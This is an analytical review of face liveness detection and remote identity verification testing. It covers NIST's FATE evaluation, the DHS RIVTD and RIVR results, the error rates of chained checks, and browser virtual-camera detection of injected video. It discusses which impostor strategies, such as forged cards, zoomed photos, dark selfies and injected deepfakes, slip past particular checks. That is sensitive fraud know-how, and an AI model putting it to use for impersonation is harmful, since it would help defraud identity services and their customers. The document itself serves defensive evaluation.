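Kira and colleagues argued that two liveness checks protect better than one, but they did not test the pair. NIST had published a test of combined checks two years earlier, in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023). NIST tested 82 passive detectors from 45 developers, then added the scores of four of the more accurate ones. The combination missed far fewer attacks of some types, but only slightly fewer of the hardest type.

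### How NIST ran the test

In January and February 2023, developers sent NIST their detectors as finished software, up to two each. NIST ran them on its own computers against images it keeps private: about 21,000 genuine faces and about 20,000 attacks of nine types, nearly all of them still photographs. For each image, a detector returned a score from −1 (certainly genuine) to +1 (certainly an attack). All 82 detectors covered impersonation, which is the main concern for a login service, and 27 also covered evasion, where a person hides their own identity, for example to enter a casino.

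The main figure for each detector is its APCER at a BPCER of 1%, which is the share of attacks it missed when NIST set its threshold to wrongly flag 1% of genuine images. A bank might care more about missed attacks, so NIST also set the threshold to miss 1% of attacks and measured the share of genuine images wrongly flagged.

NIST disclosed an attack type only when several developers could detect it well. It named silicone masks, printed photos and screens, but identified the types that were hardest to detect only by number, to discourage developers from tuning their detectors to particular attacks. As a result, outsiders cannot judge how much skill or money those attacks take.

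### The best single detectors

The table gives the share of impersonation attacks missed at a BPCER of 1%. Its last column belongs to the combination of four detectors.

| Impersonation attack | Images | Best single detector | Four detectors combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% | 0.4% |
| Type 3, flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% | 10% |
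| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Type 8, printed photo or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0% |
| Type 8, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0% |

Four detectors caught every ordinary photo and screen attack. One detector caught the silicone masks in all 207 images, though that result is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.4%. Types 1 and 4 were hard for every detector, and the lowest miss rates were 7% for Type 1 and 13% for Type 4.

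Photo attacks were harder to detect when the picture was zoomed in so that the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands were out of view. The miss rate rose from 0% to 2.8% for a detector from Idemia, from 0.1% to 3.1% for one from Kakao Brain, and from 0.3% to 4% for one from iProov. One from Alice Biometrics missed none of the ordinary photos but dropped out of the top ten on the zoomed ones, so it missed at least 6% of them. These detectors probably relied partly on the edges and hands, which a service's detector may never receive. AuthVisage, for example, crops the face before its passive check. NIST reports that zooming raised error rates for all algorithms, but in its evasion results the miss rate of a detector from Face Direct fell from 47% to 30%.

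The best detector also depends on the setting. One iProov detector had the best result on Type 1 when NIST fixed missed attacks at 1%, flagging 6.9% of genuine images. When the share of genuine images flagged (BPCER) was fixed at 1% instead, the same detector had a recorded miss rate of 100%. It failed to process 1.6% of genuine images, and NIST counts each failure as a flagged attack, so no threshold could bring its BPCER down to 1%.

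### Adding the scores

NIST combined detectors with the sum rule, which adds their scores for the same image:

$$s = s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4.$$

The total runs from −4 to +4, and a single threshold on it determines whether the image is flagged. Unlike the all-must-pass and any-may-pass rules, the sum reflects how suspicious each score is. For example, with invented thresholds of 0.5 for each detector and 1 for the sum, four scores of 0.3 would pass every detector separately but add up to 1.2, so the sum would flag the image. One score of 0.9 and three of −0.5 add up to −0.6, so the sum would pass an image that an all-must-pass rule would reject.

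For impersonation, Ngan and colleagues combined detectors from CyberLink, ID R&D, Kakao Brain and STCON. The miss rate on Type 1 fell from 7% to 0.4%, or from about 78 missed images to four or five. NIST held BPCER at 1% in both cases, so none of the gain came from rejecting more genuine users.

On Type 4 attacks the reduction was only 23%, from 13% to 10%, and the margins of error overlap. To miss no more than 1% of these attacks, a service would have to flag 15.9% of genuine images with the combination or 20% with the best single detector, and few services could accept either rate.

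This may be partly because the sum gives every detector equal weight. Individually, all four were fairly good on Type 1, missing between 7% and 18% of attacks, but on Type 4 they missed 13%, 19%, 42% and at least 59%. Their misses probably also overlap. If the misses were independent, requiring an image to pass all four detectors would miss at most 0.13 × 0.19 × 0.42 = 1% of Type 4 attacks while flagging about 4% of genuine images, far fewer than the 15.9% needed with the sum. NIST did not publish how often the detectors missed the same image, so some of this gap may come from the sum rule.

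Ngan and colleagues write that the combination beat the top detector in all impersonation categories, but at a BPCER of 1% it could only tie on silicone masks and ordinary photos, where the best miss rate was already zero. The comparison understates the gain for a service choosing a single product, because the best detector differs by attack type. Each of the four detectors that NIST combined missed at least 18% of some type, while the combination's worst miss rate was 10%. The worst rate matters more against an attacker who can choose the type. The test is also biased in the combination's favor, because NIST picked the four from the top performers on these same images and did not try the combination on new ones.

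For evasion, NIST combined a different set of four detectors, from Aware, CyberLink, Kakao Brain and Onfido. Adding their scores beat the best single detector in seven of ten categories, in one case cutting misses from 14% to 1.7%. It tied on protective face masks, where the best detectors already missed none, and did worse in two categories, with misses rising from 6% to 15% on zoomed photos and from zero to 4% on Type 5 attacks. Kakao Brain's detector had caught all 256 Type 5 attacks, while CyberLink's missed 34% and Onfido's missed 82%, so including the weaker scores made the result worse. A service could give more weight to the detectors that work best on each type of attack, but it would first have to recognize the type.

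Running the four impersonation detectors one after another would take about 11.2 seconds per image on a server, the sum of NIST's median processing times. Running them in parallel would take about 3.7 seconds, the time of the slowest detector.

### One picture for all four detectors

The four detectors NIST combined provide a narrow kind of layering because they all receive the same picture. An injected recording of the real customer could therefore pass all four, and more detectors of the same kind would not help.

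NIST's test excluded injection attacks, hardware such as depth sensors and near-infrared lighting, and any check that asks the user to do something. In 2022, when NIST was drafting the test, Biometric Update's *NIST plans new biometrics test for presentation attack detection systems* reported that the Department of Homeland Security planned its own project, which would include hardware-based detection. The NIST images came from a fixed camera, with a cooperative subject near the centre of the frame, so they may not represent images from a handheld phone. NIST did not run a face matcher, so its figures are APCER, not IAPAR.

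NIST tested one way of adding evidence, by giving detectors a whole video instead of one still from the same attempt. Among 79 impersonation attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 6% for the detector from Alice Biometrics but rose from 1% to 4% for one from Kakao Brain. With so few attacks, one miss changes the rate by more than a percentage point.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Several newer experiments compare one check with another, or one model with several, on the same attacks. None tests a complete service with and without one of its layers.

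The Brno experiment with live face swaps comes closest to measuring what one layer adds. One detector's AUC was 0.110 higher (95% interval 0.032 to 0.161) when volunteers made the requested movements than when they held still, and the result barely changed when Firc and colleagues used only the first five movements. But their full system also included a second detector, an identity tracker and a time limit, and the comparison left out all of these. The full system's error rates therefore cannot be divided among the layers, and nobody measured how it performs without the movement requests. The experiment also did not test face matching.

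*Doctor Trigger* (2026), which is about checking released face images, not logins, shows more clearly how separate checks fail. It scored face swaps by how far they departed from a stored template, with an image-only detector, and with a model tied to a record of the genuine image. All three had an AUC of at least 0.996 on ordinary swaps. The researchers then altered the swaps to fool a deepfake detector. The image-only AUC fell to 0.000, meaning that every altered swap looked less suspicious than every genuine image, while the other two AUCs were still 0.969 and 0.936. Requiring an image to pass all three checks would keep the benefit of the two that still worked, whereas simply adding the scores could let a confident wrong score cancel them. A different attack, which worked by querying the scores, weakened all three checks.

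One fake may also pass two checks that seem to do different jobs. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* assumes a live deepfake that passes both the face match and the liveness check because it resembles the victim and moves on request.

Other researchers train a single model on both physical and digital attacks instead of two specialized models. In *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches for eight methods on the same five test collections, three of physical attacks and two of deepfakes. They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where missed attacks and wrongful rejections are equally common. Averaged over the five collections, joint training lowered this rate for three methods and raised it for five. Their own method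 improved from 16.1% to 12.3%, and DeepPixBiS, the network behind AuthVisage's passive check, improved from 30.0% to 28.6%. Another recent method, FA³-CLIP, got worse, from 16.7% to 18.7%.

The comparison favours the specialists because each one faced only the kind of attack it had trained on. In real use, the kind of attack is not known in advance, so a service would have to run both specialists on every login and would wrongly reject any genuine user whom either one rejected. A fair test would compare the pair with the joint model at the same BPCER.

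Joint models can score well, and the one in *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) achieved an ACER of 2.10% in a 2025 competition. But they lose much of their accuracy on attacks missing from their training data. On a new collection with 54 kinds of attack, the method from Liu and colleagues had an ACER of 7.3% when trained on every kind, and 25.7% when trained on simpler kinds and tested on 3D masks and AI-generated faces. *Mixture-of-Attack-Experts with Class Regularization for Unified Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) reports an ACER of 0.37% on familiar kinds. When its model was trained on only physical or only digital attacks and tested on the other, the ACER averaged 15.13%, and the two results differ so much that the worse one must be above 23%.

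*Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (Kunwar and Rattani, 2025) combines face matching and attack detection in one network. Retraining the whole network to detect attacks lowered its matching accuracy from 99.43% to 95.03% on one dataset and from 95.23% to 86.50% on another. Kunwar and Rattani avoided this loss by freezing the matching network and attaching a small detector to one of its middle layers. The detector was 97.2% accurate on a deepfake dataset but only 79.1% accurate on a dataset of printed photos and replays, where labeling every image an attack would have scored 75%. They measured matching and detection separately and did not count how many attacks would pass both.

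## The US Homeland Security tests of remote identity checks

Each detector in NIST's test judged only a picture of a face. A bank that opens accounts online also asks for an identity card. The customer photographs the card and then takes a selfie. One program judges whether the card is genuine, a check the industry calls document validation. A matcher compares the selfie with the portrait on the card, which takes the place of the stored template. A PAD check judges whether the selfie shows a live person.

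The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) calls this procedure remote identity validation. DHS tested commercial products in a demonstration in 2023 and 2024 and again in a 2025 contest. Both times, it tested each of the three checks in a separate track, so the results show how well each check works alone. DHS did not measure how many impostors would get through all three.

*Biometric and Identity Technology Testing and Standards Activities* (Vemury, 2022), a set of DHS slides, describes three types of test. A technology test reruns stored images to study one component, as NIST did. In a scenario test, newly recruited people use a complete system as intended under controlled conditions. An operational test measures one system in service. The DHS tests used new volunteers and ordinary smartphones, like a scenario test, but examined one component at a time.

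### The 2023–2024 demonstration

The Maryland Test Facility hosted the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) for DHS. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes the demonstration's three tracks.

In the document track, DHS tested 12 systems on 1,000 genuine state-issued cards and 1,000 fakes. Their accuracy depended on which state issued the card and which phone took the picture. DHS never released the detailed results, but it recommended that buyers choose systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST included that recommendation in its identity guidelines.

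In the matching track, 16 systems compared selfies with card portraits, using images from 1,633 volunteers. With the threshold set to accept one random impostor in 10,000, nine systems wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of genuine users. Impostors from the same demographic group as their victim were accepted ten times as often as random ones. Fifty-five percent of the errors occurred while the software was extracting a face from the card.

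The PAD track involved 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks, against six active and 15 passive systems. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of printed photos and screens, while the worst missed 88%. The median active system rejected 15% of honest users, and the worst rejected 59%. The active systems' error rate on honest users was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for people aged 46 and over. The median passive system rejected no honest users, though the worst rejected 38%.

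ID R&D later revealed that it had entered one of the two passive systems with a perfect score against attacks. That system's rate of wrongful rejections was under the 3% limit on both Android phones but over it on the iPhone, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*.

### Liveness results from the 2025 Rally

DHS used the demonstration's results to set the benchmarks for its next test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally. For every measure, it chose a threshold for an effective product and a stricter goal. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of the 16 systems in the matching track met all the thresholds and five met the goals.

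The PAD results came out in 2026 without vendors' names, although the best performers soon identified themselves. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives the scores for twelve passive and six active systems. Eight passive systems met the threshold for wrongful rejections (BPCER), but only one met the threshold for missed attacks (APCER). Two active systems met the BPCER threshold and three met the APCER threshold. Most passive systems therefore rejected few genuine users but missed too many attacks, while active systems were more likely to exceed the limit on wrongful rejections.

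| System | Vendor | Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-P 9, passive | Paravision | 1.7% | under 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| PAD-A 5, active | Idemia Public Security | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| PAD-A 2, active | Identy.io | 0% | 6% | about 18 seconds |

The first two were the only systems to meet every threshold. Identy.io's software stopped all the attacks, but its wrongful rejection rate on iPhones was 6%, one percentage point above the 5% threshold. On Android phones the rate was 3.4%, according to the company's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026).

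The times in the table measure different things for active and passive systems. Active systems ran live with users, so their times cover the whole transaction, including reading the instructions and moving. Passive systems processed images that DHS had already collected, so the 2.3 seconds is only the software's running time. The rejection rates also cover different things, because an active system's rate includes people who could not follow the instructions, while a passive system's rate leaves out failures caused by trouble using the camera.

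Paravision's chief product officer told Biometric Update that the idea of passive liveness as the weaker option "is simply no longer the case", but the company's result supports that for only one product. The other eleven passive systems all failed to meet the threshold, and Paravision says the next-best one missed attacks at eight times the rate of its own system, which would be about 14%. A buyer who chose a passive product because passive checks had done well in the Rally would probably get one that misses far more attacks than PAD-P 9.

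The company Aware entered both an active and a passive system. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the active system blocked every attack in classes A and B, and the passive one blocked every attack in class C. Each must have missed at least one attack outside the classes it fully blocked, because only Identy.io's system stopped everything. If the three classes cover all the attacks, a service that required users to pass both of Aware's checks would have stopped every attack. But DHS scored the two systems separately, and requiring both would also have turned away any genuine user whom either one wrongly rejected.

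### Dim rooms and automatic capture

A passive detector's score depends on the picture it receives, and customers take selfies wherever they happen to be. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. Most of them work at the laboratory of SAIC, the contractor that ran the volunteer tests for DHS. In September 2024 the team photographed 634 paid volunteers with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, and ran the pictures through nine passive PAD systems, each from a different commercial vendor.

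The volunteers took part in up to three scenarios. In "office light" (600 to 650 lux), a staff member guided the volunteer and checked the picture. "Low light" had the same guidance at 0 to 20 lux, from darkness to a dimly lit room. In "automatic capture", the volunteer worked alone in good light, following on-screen instructions while an app checked the face's size and position and took the picture. Everyone did the automatic capture, and about half did the other two.

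Vendors had configured their systems to reject 1% of genuine users. Howard and colleagues counted a system as acceptable if it rejected fewer than 3% on each of the three phones, with a failure to respond counted as a rejection. The table gives each system's rejection rate on its worst phone.

| System | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
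| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Share below 3% | 78% | 44% | 11% |

Only system G stayed below 3% throughout. System C rejected nobody in good light, but in low light it rejected 66% of users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Galaxy. A vendor that tested it only on a Galaxy would have seen only a small problem. System D did well in low light on two of the phones and failed mainly with automatic capture, while system B failed everywhere. The lighting scenarios had roughly 300 people per phone, and systems A and I missed the 3% limit in low light by only about six people, so the 11% is a little harsh. The gaps for C, E and F are much too large to be due to chance.

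To estimate the effect on a typical system, Howard and colleagues fitted a model to the error counts:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + v_{\text{system}} + v_{\text{phone}} + \beta_{\text{scenario}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of rejecting a genuine user, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. The two $v$ terms let each system, and each phone within a system, have its own error level. The scenario term is zero for office light, 0.70 for automatic capture and 1.40 for low light, so automatic capture multiplies the odds of an error by $e^{0.70} \approx 2$ and low light by $e^{1.40} \approx 4$. A typical system that rejects 1.4% of genuine users in office light would reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. Phones mattered almost as much as vendors. Within one standard deviation of the typical system, the office-light rate ranges from 0.3% to 6.3% across vendors and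 from 0.5% to 3.9% across phones.

The automatic-capture scenario also had warmer and more frontal lighting than the office scenario, so some of the doubling may come from the light. A staff member helped with the low-light pictures, but a customer alone at home in the evening would not have that help. If the two effects add up in the model, that customer would be rejected about 10% of the time, though nobody tested this combination.

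Howard and colleagues staged no attacks, so they did not measure whether poor conditions also help attackers. They do warn that this could happen indirectly. Nearly everyone who uses a service is genuine, so its owner hears mostly about wrongful rejections and may loosen the threshold to reduce them. The looser threshold then applies to attackers too, even in good light. Loosening it only for dark pictures would not solve the problem, because an attacker can choose to send a dark picture. NIST's combination of four detectors has the same weakness, because its low miss rates depend on a threshold that rejects exactly 1% of genuine images, and most of these nine systems did not stay near 1% once conditions changed.

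### Document checks

The document track of the Rally had the worst results. Biometric Update's *Inside DHS’s RIVR* (2026) explains that DHS tested the systems on smartphone photographs of genuine and counterfeit cards and measured the error rates itself. Some of the counterfeits came from the forensic side of Homeland Security Investigations. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that, of the seven systems tested, five accepted too many counterfeits and four rejected too many genuine cards. Only one, DVS 6, met the thresholds for both error rates and for processing failures.

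The other systems usually did well on one measure and badly on another. DVS 5 rejected 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of fakes. DVS 3 accepted just under 5.7% of fakes, which met the threshold, but it was the only system with too many processing failures. DVS 4 rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and still accepted more than 10% of fakes, so it was at least three times as likely to accept a fake as a genuine card.

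The vendor Microblink reports that its system accepted 0.88% of fakes and rejected 3.15% of genuine cards, with no processing failures. These figures are consistent with the results for DVS 6. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) adds that nearly half of the systems did no better than chance. Microblink has an interest in this account, but the published results for DVS 4 support it.

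### What honest customers lose along the chain

A customer must pass all three checks to open an account, so the all-must-pass rule applies and wrongful rejections accumulate. For three independent checks, the earlier formula becomes $1-(1-q_1)(1-q_2)(1-q_3)$. The table applies it to the published figures, using a 1% rejection rate for the matcher. Nine of the 16 systems in the demonstration had a lower rate.

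| PAD check in the chain | PAD rejects | Document check rejects | Matcher rejects | Whole chain rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-P 9 | 0.5% | 3.15% | 1% | 4.6% |
| PAD-A 5 | 4.8% | 3.15% | 1% | 8.7% |
| Howard's typical passive system, low light | 5.4% | 3.15% | 1% | 9.3% |
| Any system exactly at the Rally's thresholds | 5% | 10% | 1% | 15.4% |
| Howard's system D, automatic capture, Galaxy | 21% | 3.15% | 1% | 24.3% |

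The fourth row is the most troubling for a buyer, because a service could choose products that each meet DHS's standard for effectiveness and still turn away about one honest customer in seven.

These totals do not depend much on the independence assumption. If the same people failed every check, perhaps because they were all in dark rooms, the total would equal the largest single rate. If no one failed more than one check, it would equal the sum of the rates. For PAD-A 5, the total is therefore between 4.8% and 9%. Allowing second attempts would lower it but would also give attackers a second attempt.

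If 100,000 people applied for accounts and 1,000 of them were impostors, the chain with PAD-A 5 would turn away about 8,600 honest applicants while stopping at most 1,000 impostors. Rejecting that many honest applicants creates pressure to loosen the threshold.

### Multiplying false acceptances

The same reasoning for attackers gives a very reassuring number. PAD-P 9 missed 1.7% of presentation attacks, and Microblink's system accepted 0.88% of fake cards. An impostor who shows a false face and a forged card has to get past both. If the two checks err independently, the chance is

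$$0.017 \times 0.0088 = 0.00015,$$

or about one in 6,700. With DVS 5 in place of Microblink's system, it would be 0.23%, about one in 430.

That product is a guess, because DHS has no count of attackers who passed both checks. The people who showed masks to the PAD systems in the Rally did not carry the forged cards used to test the document systems. The two separate rates show only that the joint rate is between zero and 0.88%, the smaller of the two. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the errors would raise the joint rate from 0.015% to 0.14%, about nine times as high. Such a correlation is plausible, since an attacker who can afford a good mask can probably afford a good forgery too. The estimated joint rate could be off by a factor of nearly sixty, compared with a factor of two or so for wrongful rejections.

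Combining the products could also change their published rates. Vemury warns that subsystems may not work together as expected, and that their interactions can introduce errors that affect the whole system. This had already happened in the demonstration, where most matching errors for genuine users came from the picture of the card. The published rates would also no longer apply if a service reset each product's threshold after combining them.

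A more basic problem is that few attackers need to beat both checks. The next table lists what an impostor might present and which check would have to stop it. It uses the two products above and the matching results from the demonstration.

| What the impostor brings | The check that has to fail | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's genuine card and their own face | Matcher | 0.01%, or about 0.1% if the two people are demographically alike |
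| Another person's genuine card and a false copy of that person's face | PAD | 1.7% |
| A forged card with their own portrait, and their own face | Document check | 0.88% |
| A forged card with the victim's portrait, and a false copy of the victim's face | PAD and document check | 0.015% if independent |

The product applies only to the last row, which an attacker has little reason to choose. In the third row, the PAD check correctly finds a live person and the matcher correctly finds that the face and the portrait agree, so neither stops the attack. The service might well choose DVS 5 because it rejects so few customers, but this route would then succeed 13.8% of the time, however good the liveness detection was. A system protection can help, for example by comparing the card's details with the issuing authority's records, but DHS tested no such check.

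Three checks in sequence give less protection than their number suggests, because on most attack paths only one of them has anything to detect.

To measure the whole chain, testers would have to take both false faces and forged cards through every check and count how often both succeed together. SAIC (2026) says organizations rarely test at this scale partly because realistic private data is scarce, large tests are expensive, and fragmented system architectures make evaluation harder. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, finds that no evaluation framework covers both physical fakes shown to a camera and images that attackers have altered digitally or injected.

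### The expansion announced in September 2026

The liveness track of the 2025 Rally used presentation attacks with photographs, displays and masks, according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. DHS announced a broader next Rally on 21 September 2026. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the tests will explicitly target deepfakes and identity documents made with AI. According to Newsroom America's summary, the DHS release lists staggered applications for document validation, selfie matching, attack detection and deepfake data sharing.

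DHS has since set benchmarks for four areas, including deepfake detection, and is using tougher datasets, according to Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (2026). It plans to repeat the tests regularly and to publish results under vendors' names from the third Rally onward. Names would make the results much more useful to buyers, who currently depend on vendors with good scores to identify themselves.

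The deepfake benchmark adds the kind of false face that impostors are most likely to inject, but it may not measure protection against injection itself, which can also use genuine recordings. The separate applications suggest that DHS will keep scoring each check on its own. If so, the share of impostors who get through a complete service could remain unknown even if a vendor met every benchmark in the second Rally.

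## Detecting a virtual camera in the browser

The deepfake benchmark that DHS has announced concerns the content of a picture, but a service can also check where the picture came from, because an injected face never passes through the customer's camera. Virtual-camera detection is the most direct way to do this in a web browser. It tries to tell whether the video comes from a physical camera or from a program that imitates one. In the most detailed published test of the method, the detector caught most injected video but also flagged at least one in seven genuine users.

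### Three layers against injected video

In *How Video Injection Attacks Can Even Challenge State-of-the-Art...* (2023), Carta, Huynh and colleagues set out a three-layer scheme, with virtual-camera detection between PAD and ordinary IT security. According to ISO's draft on injection, the team attacked state-of-the-art PAD systems with injected video. The paper's title gives their conclusion that such attacks can challenge even these systems.

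In the slides *Injection attack*, Carta (2025) explains why an attacker would inject a video instead of holding a screen up to the camera. Good liveness detectors now easily recognize a screen, which fits NIST's finding that four detectors caught every ordinary photo and screen attack. An injected video involves no screen and loses little or no quality on its way to the service.

Xu and colleagues found in experiments that current models perform poorly against injected deepfakes, replayed genuine footage and adversarial noise, meaning small changes to a picture that change a model's decision without making a person suspicious. None of these attacks affects a check that doesn't examine the picture. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs compares biometric spoof evaluations, urges attention to injection attacks* reports that the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI has also concluded that PAD alone does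 not provide the required level of security.

### How the detector tests the video source

Companies use virtual-camera detection widely, but researchers have published very little about how it works. Carta and colleagues mention it as one layer of the French company Unissey's product but do not explain the method. *Virtual camera detection*, published in December 2025 by Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan, describes and tests a detector that works from an ordinary web page and does not use the face.

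A web page can ask the browser for video with a different height or frame rate. During the login, Verigram's page makes a series of such requests, some for unusual values. Each time, it records the requested value, the value the browser reported, the actual value in the video, and how long the change took. Physical and virtual cameras tend to differ in their timing and in whether a reported change actually happens. The differences are subtle and also depend on the operating system, browser and camera model, so no single measurement is enough to distinguish the two.

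The researchers left out the camera's name because it revealed the software in only 734 of the 2,812 attack sessions. In the rest, the name was missing or disguised.

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees on the measurements. A decision tree sorts sessions through a series of yes-or-no tests. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in turn, training each one to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers tried two versions, Histogram Gradient Boosting and CatBoost, and a combination of both. All three performed about equally well, which supports their view that good data matters more here than a complex model.

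The data came from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, some with prepared images or video and some with live face swaps. The table adds up the published counts by platform.

| Platform | Genuine sessions | Attack sessions | Attacks as share of platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 23,069 | 1,066 | 4.4% |
| iOS | 4,058 | 155 | 3.7% |
| Windows | 2,241 | 1,185 | 34.6% |
| Mac | 623 | 181 | 22.5% |
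| Linux | 9 | 225 | 96.2% |
| Total | 30,000 | 2,812 | 8.6% |

The researchers trained the models on 60% of the sessions, validated them on 20% and tested them on the remaining 20%, with a similar mix of genuine and attack sessions in each set. The test set therefore held about 6,000 genuine sessions and 560 attacks. They do not mention keeping all sessions from one device in the same set. If one attacker's repeated attempts ended up in both the training and test sets, the results would overstate the models' performance.

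A bigger worry is that attacks were far more common among sessions from computers than from phones, so a model could do fairly well just by using the camera's behavior to identify computers. Flagging every Windows, Mac and Linux session, without testing the camera, would have caught 57% of the attacks and flagged only 9.6% of genuine sessions. The detector does better than that, but some of its accuracy may come from the same shortcut. If so, most of the genuine users it wrongly flags would be on computers. The data include only nine genuine Linux sessions, so they provide almost no evidence about how well the detector works for genuine Linux users.

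The researchers used the video and metadata to label sessions as attacks or genuine, so they would have labeled any fake that fooled them as genuine. The miss rates therefore cover only the attacks they recognized.

### The trade-off

All three models had an AUC above 0.9. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a service has to choose one, and Kurmankhojayev and colleagues report results for three.

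| Attacks missed (APCER) | Genuine users flagged (BPCER) | Average of the two (ACER) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 12.3% |
| 1% | 68.3% | 34.7% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 45.9% |

At the loosest setting, the check flags about one genuine user in seven. The middle setting flags two in three, and the strictest flags nearly everyone. The two stricter settings also depend on very few attacks. The middle setting allows 1% of the 560 attack sessions to be missed, which is five or six sessions, so its threshold depends on the few attacks that looked most like real cameras. The strictest allows 0.1%, or about half a session, so it missed one attack at most. Even with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.5%.

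The researchers nevertheless write that the model kept a low false positive rate and could screen sessions "without significantly impacting user experience". Their table does not support this, because it shows a BPCER of 14.6%, nearly three times the 5% that DHS allowed liveness products in its Rally. That rate is just under the 15% maximum that ISO's injection draft recommends for a product under evaluation, and adding a matcher that rejects 1% of genuine users would bring the total to 15.5%.

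Training on more data may help. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues report that the same models improved noticeably with a larger dataset, but they give no figures.

Their main reply to the trade-off is that virtual-camera detection is only one layer among several. A service could set a loose threshold and leave the attacks it misses to later checks, such as liveness detection and requests that the user move. Whether this works depends on how rare attacks are and on what happens to the people the check flags.

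### What a flag means when attacks are rare

Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is an attack. At its loosest setting, the check flags 14.6% of genuine sessions and 90% of attacks. If the service blocks every flagged session, then out of 1,000 sessions it turns away about 146 genuine customers and has a 90% chance of stopping the one attack. Later layers can catch an attack that the check missed, but they cannot readmit customers it has already turned away.

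Tightening the threshold makes a flag less informative. At the strictest setting, the check flags 917 of the 1,000 sessions, and about one in 918 flagged sessions is an attack, compared with one in 1,000 before any check.

When attacks are more common, a larger share of flagged sessions are attacks. If 1 session in 100 is an attack, about 1 flagged session in 17 is an attack at the loosest setting. Services seldom publish their attack rates. Carta cites a figure from iProov, a company that sells protection against injection attacks, that these attacks increased 783% in 2024, but a percentage increase without a starting count does not give the share of sessions that are attacks.

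The claim that later layers will catch attacks the camera check misses also needs evidence. Liveness detection is the obvious later layer, but Kurmankhojayev and colleagues justify their detector partly by arguing that presentation attack detection is increasingly vulnerable to realistic injected deepfakes. They evaluated only the camera check, so they did not measure how many attacks pass both it and liveness detection.

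The check responds to the behavior of one combination of device, browser and software, which is likely to behave much the same way on each attempt. An attacker whose combination passes once can probably pass again, while most others will keep failing, so the 10% miss rate also can't be treated as an independent chance on each attempt.

### A risk signal instead of a gate

The same detector is more useful if the service uses its score to decide how closely to check each session. The three published thresholds divide sessions into four groups, which the table shows for one million sessions, again assuming that 1 in 1,000 is an attack.

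| Result of the camera check | Genuine sessions | Attacks | Attacks as share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at all three settings | 146,000 | 900 | 1 in 160 |
| Flagged at the two stricter settings | 536,000 | 90 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Flagged only at the strictest setting | 234,000 | 9 | 1 in 26,000 |
| Never flagged | 83,000 | 1 | 1 in 83,000 |

The last two rows are rough estimates because so few test attacks fell there. The first row is much more reliable. It contains 90% of the attacks in about 15% of the sessions, but almost everyone in it is honest. This is a good reason to ask these users for further verification, but not to refuse them. Some honest people also install virtual cameras, for example to change their background in video calls.

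A service could also add the movement check that Firc and colleagues tested. It suits this case because every face swap in their experiment reached the service through a virtual camera. Their system missed 2.8% of the attacks and rejected 11.1% of genuine sessions. The next table combines those rates with the loosest setting of the camera check and a passive PAD check, which is assigned the invented miss rate of 40% for injected video used earlier. The table assumes that the checks err independently and leaves out genuine users whom PAD rejects.

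| What the service does | Injected attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| PAD only | 40% | 0% |
| PAD, and refuses flagged sessions | 4% | 14.6% |
| PAD, and gives flagged sessions the movement check | 5% | 1.6% |
| PAD, and gives everyone the movement check, with no camera check | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| PAD, and requires everyone to pass both other checks | 0.1% | 24.1% |

With these numbers, refusing flagged sessions is a bad choice. Giving everyone the movement check would stop more attacks and reject fewer genuine users, although each login would take about 19 seconds longer. Giving it only to sessions flagged by the camera check would lower the share of attacks stopped by one percentage point compared with refusing those sessions, but it would cut wrongful rejections by about 90%, and only about 15% of users would have to move.

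Most of the remaining 5% comes from attacks that skip the movement check because the camera check never flagged them. AuthVisage has the same weakness. A service could reduce it by also requiring the movement check for every large payment.

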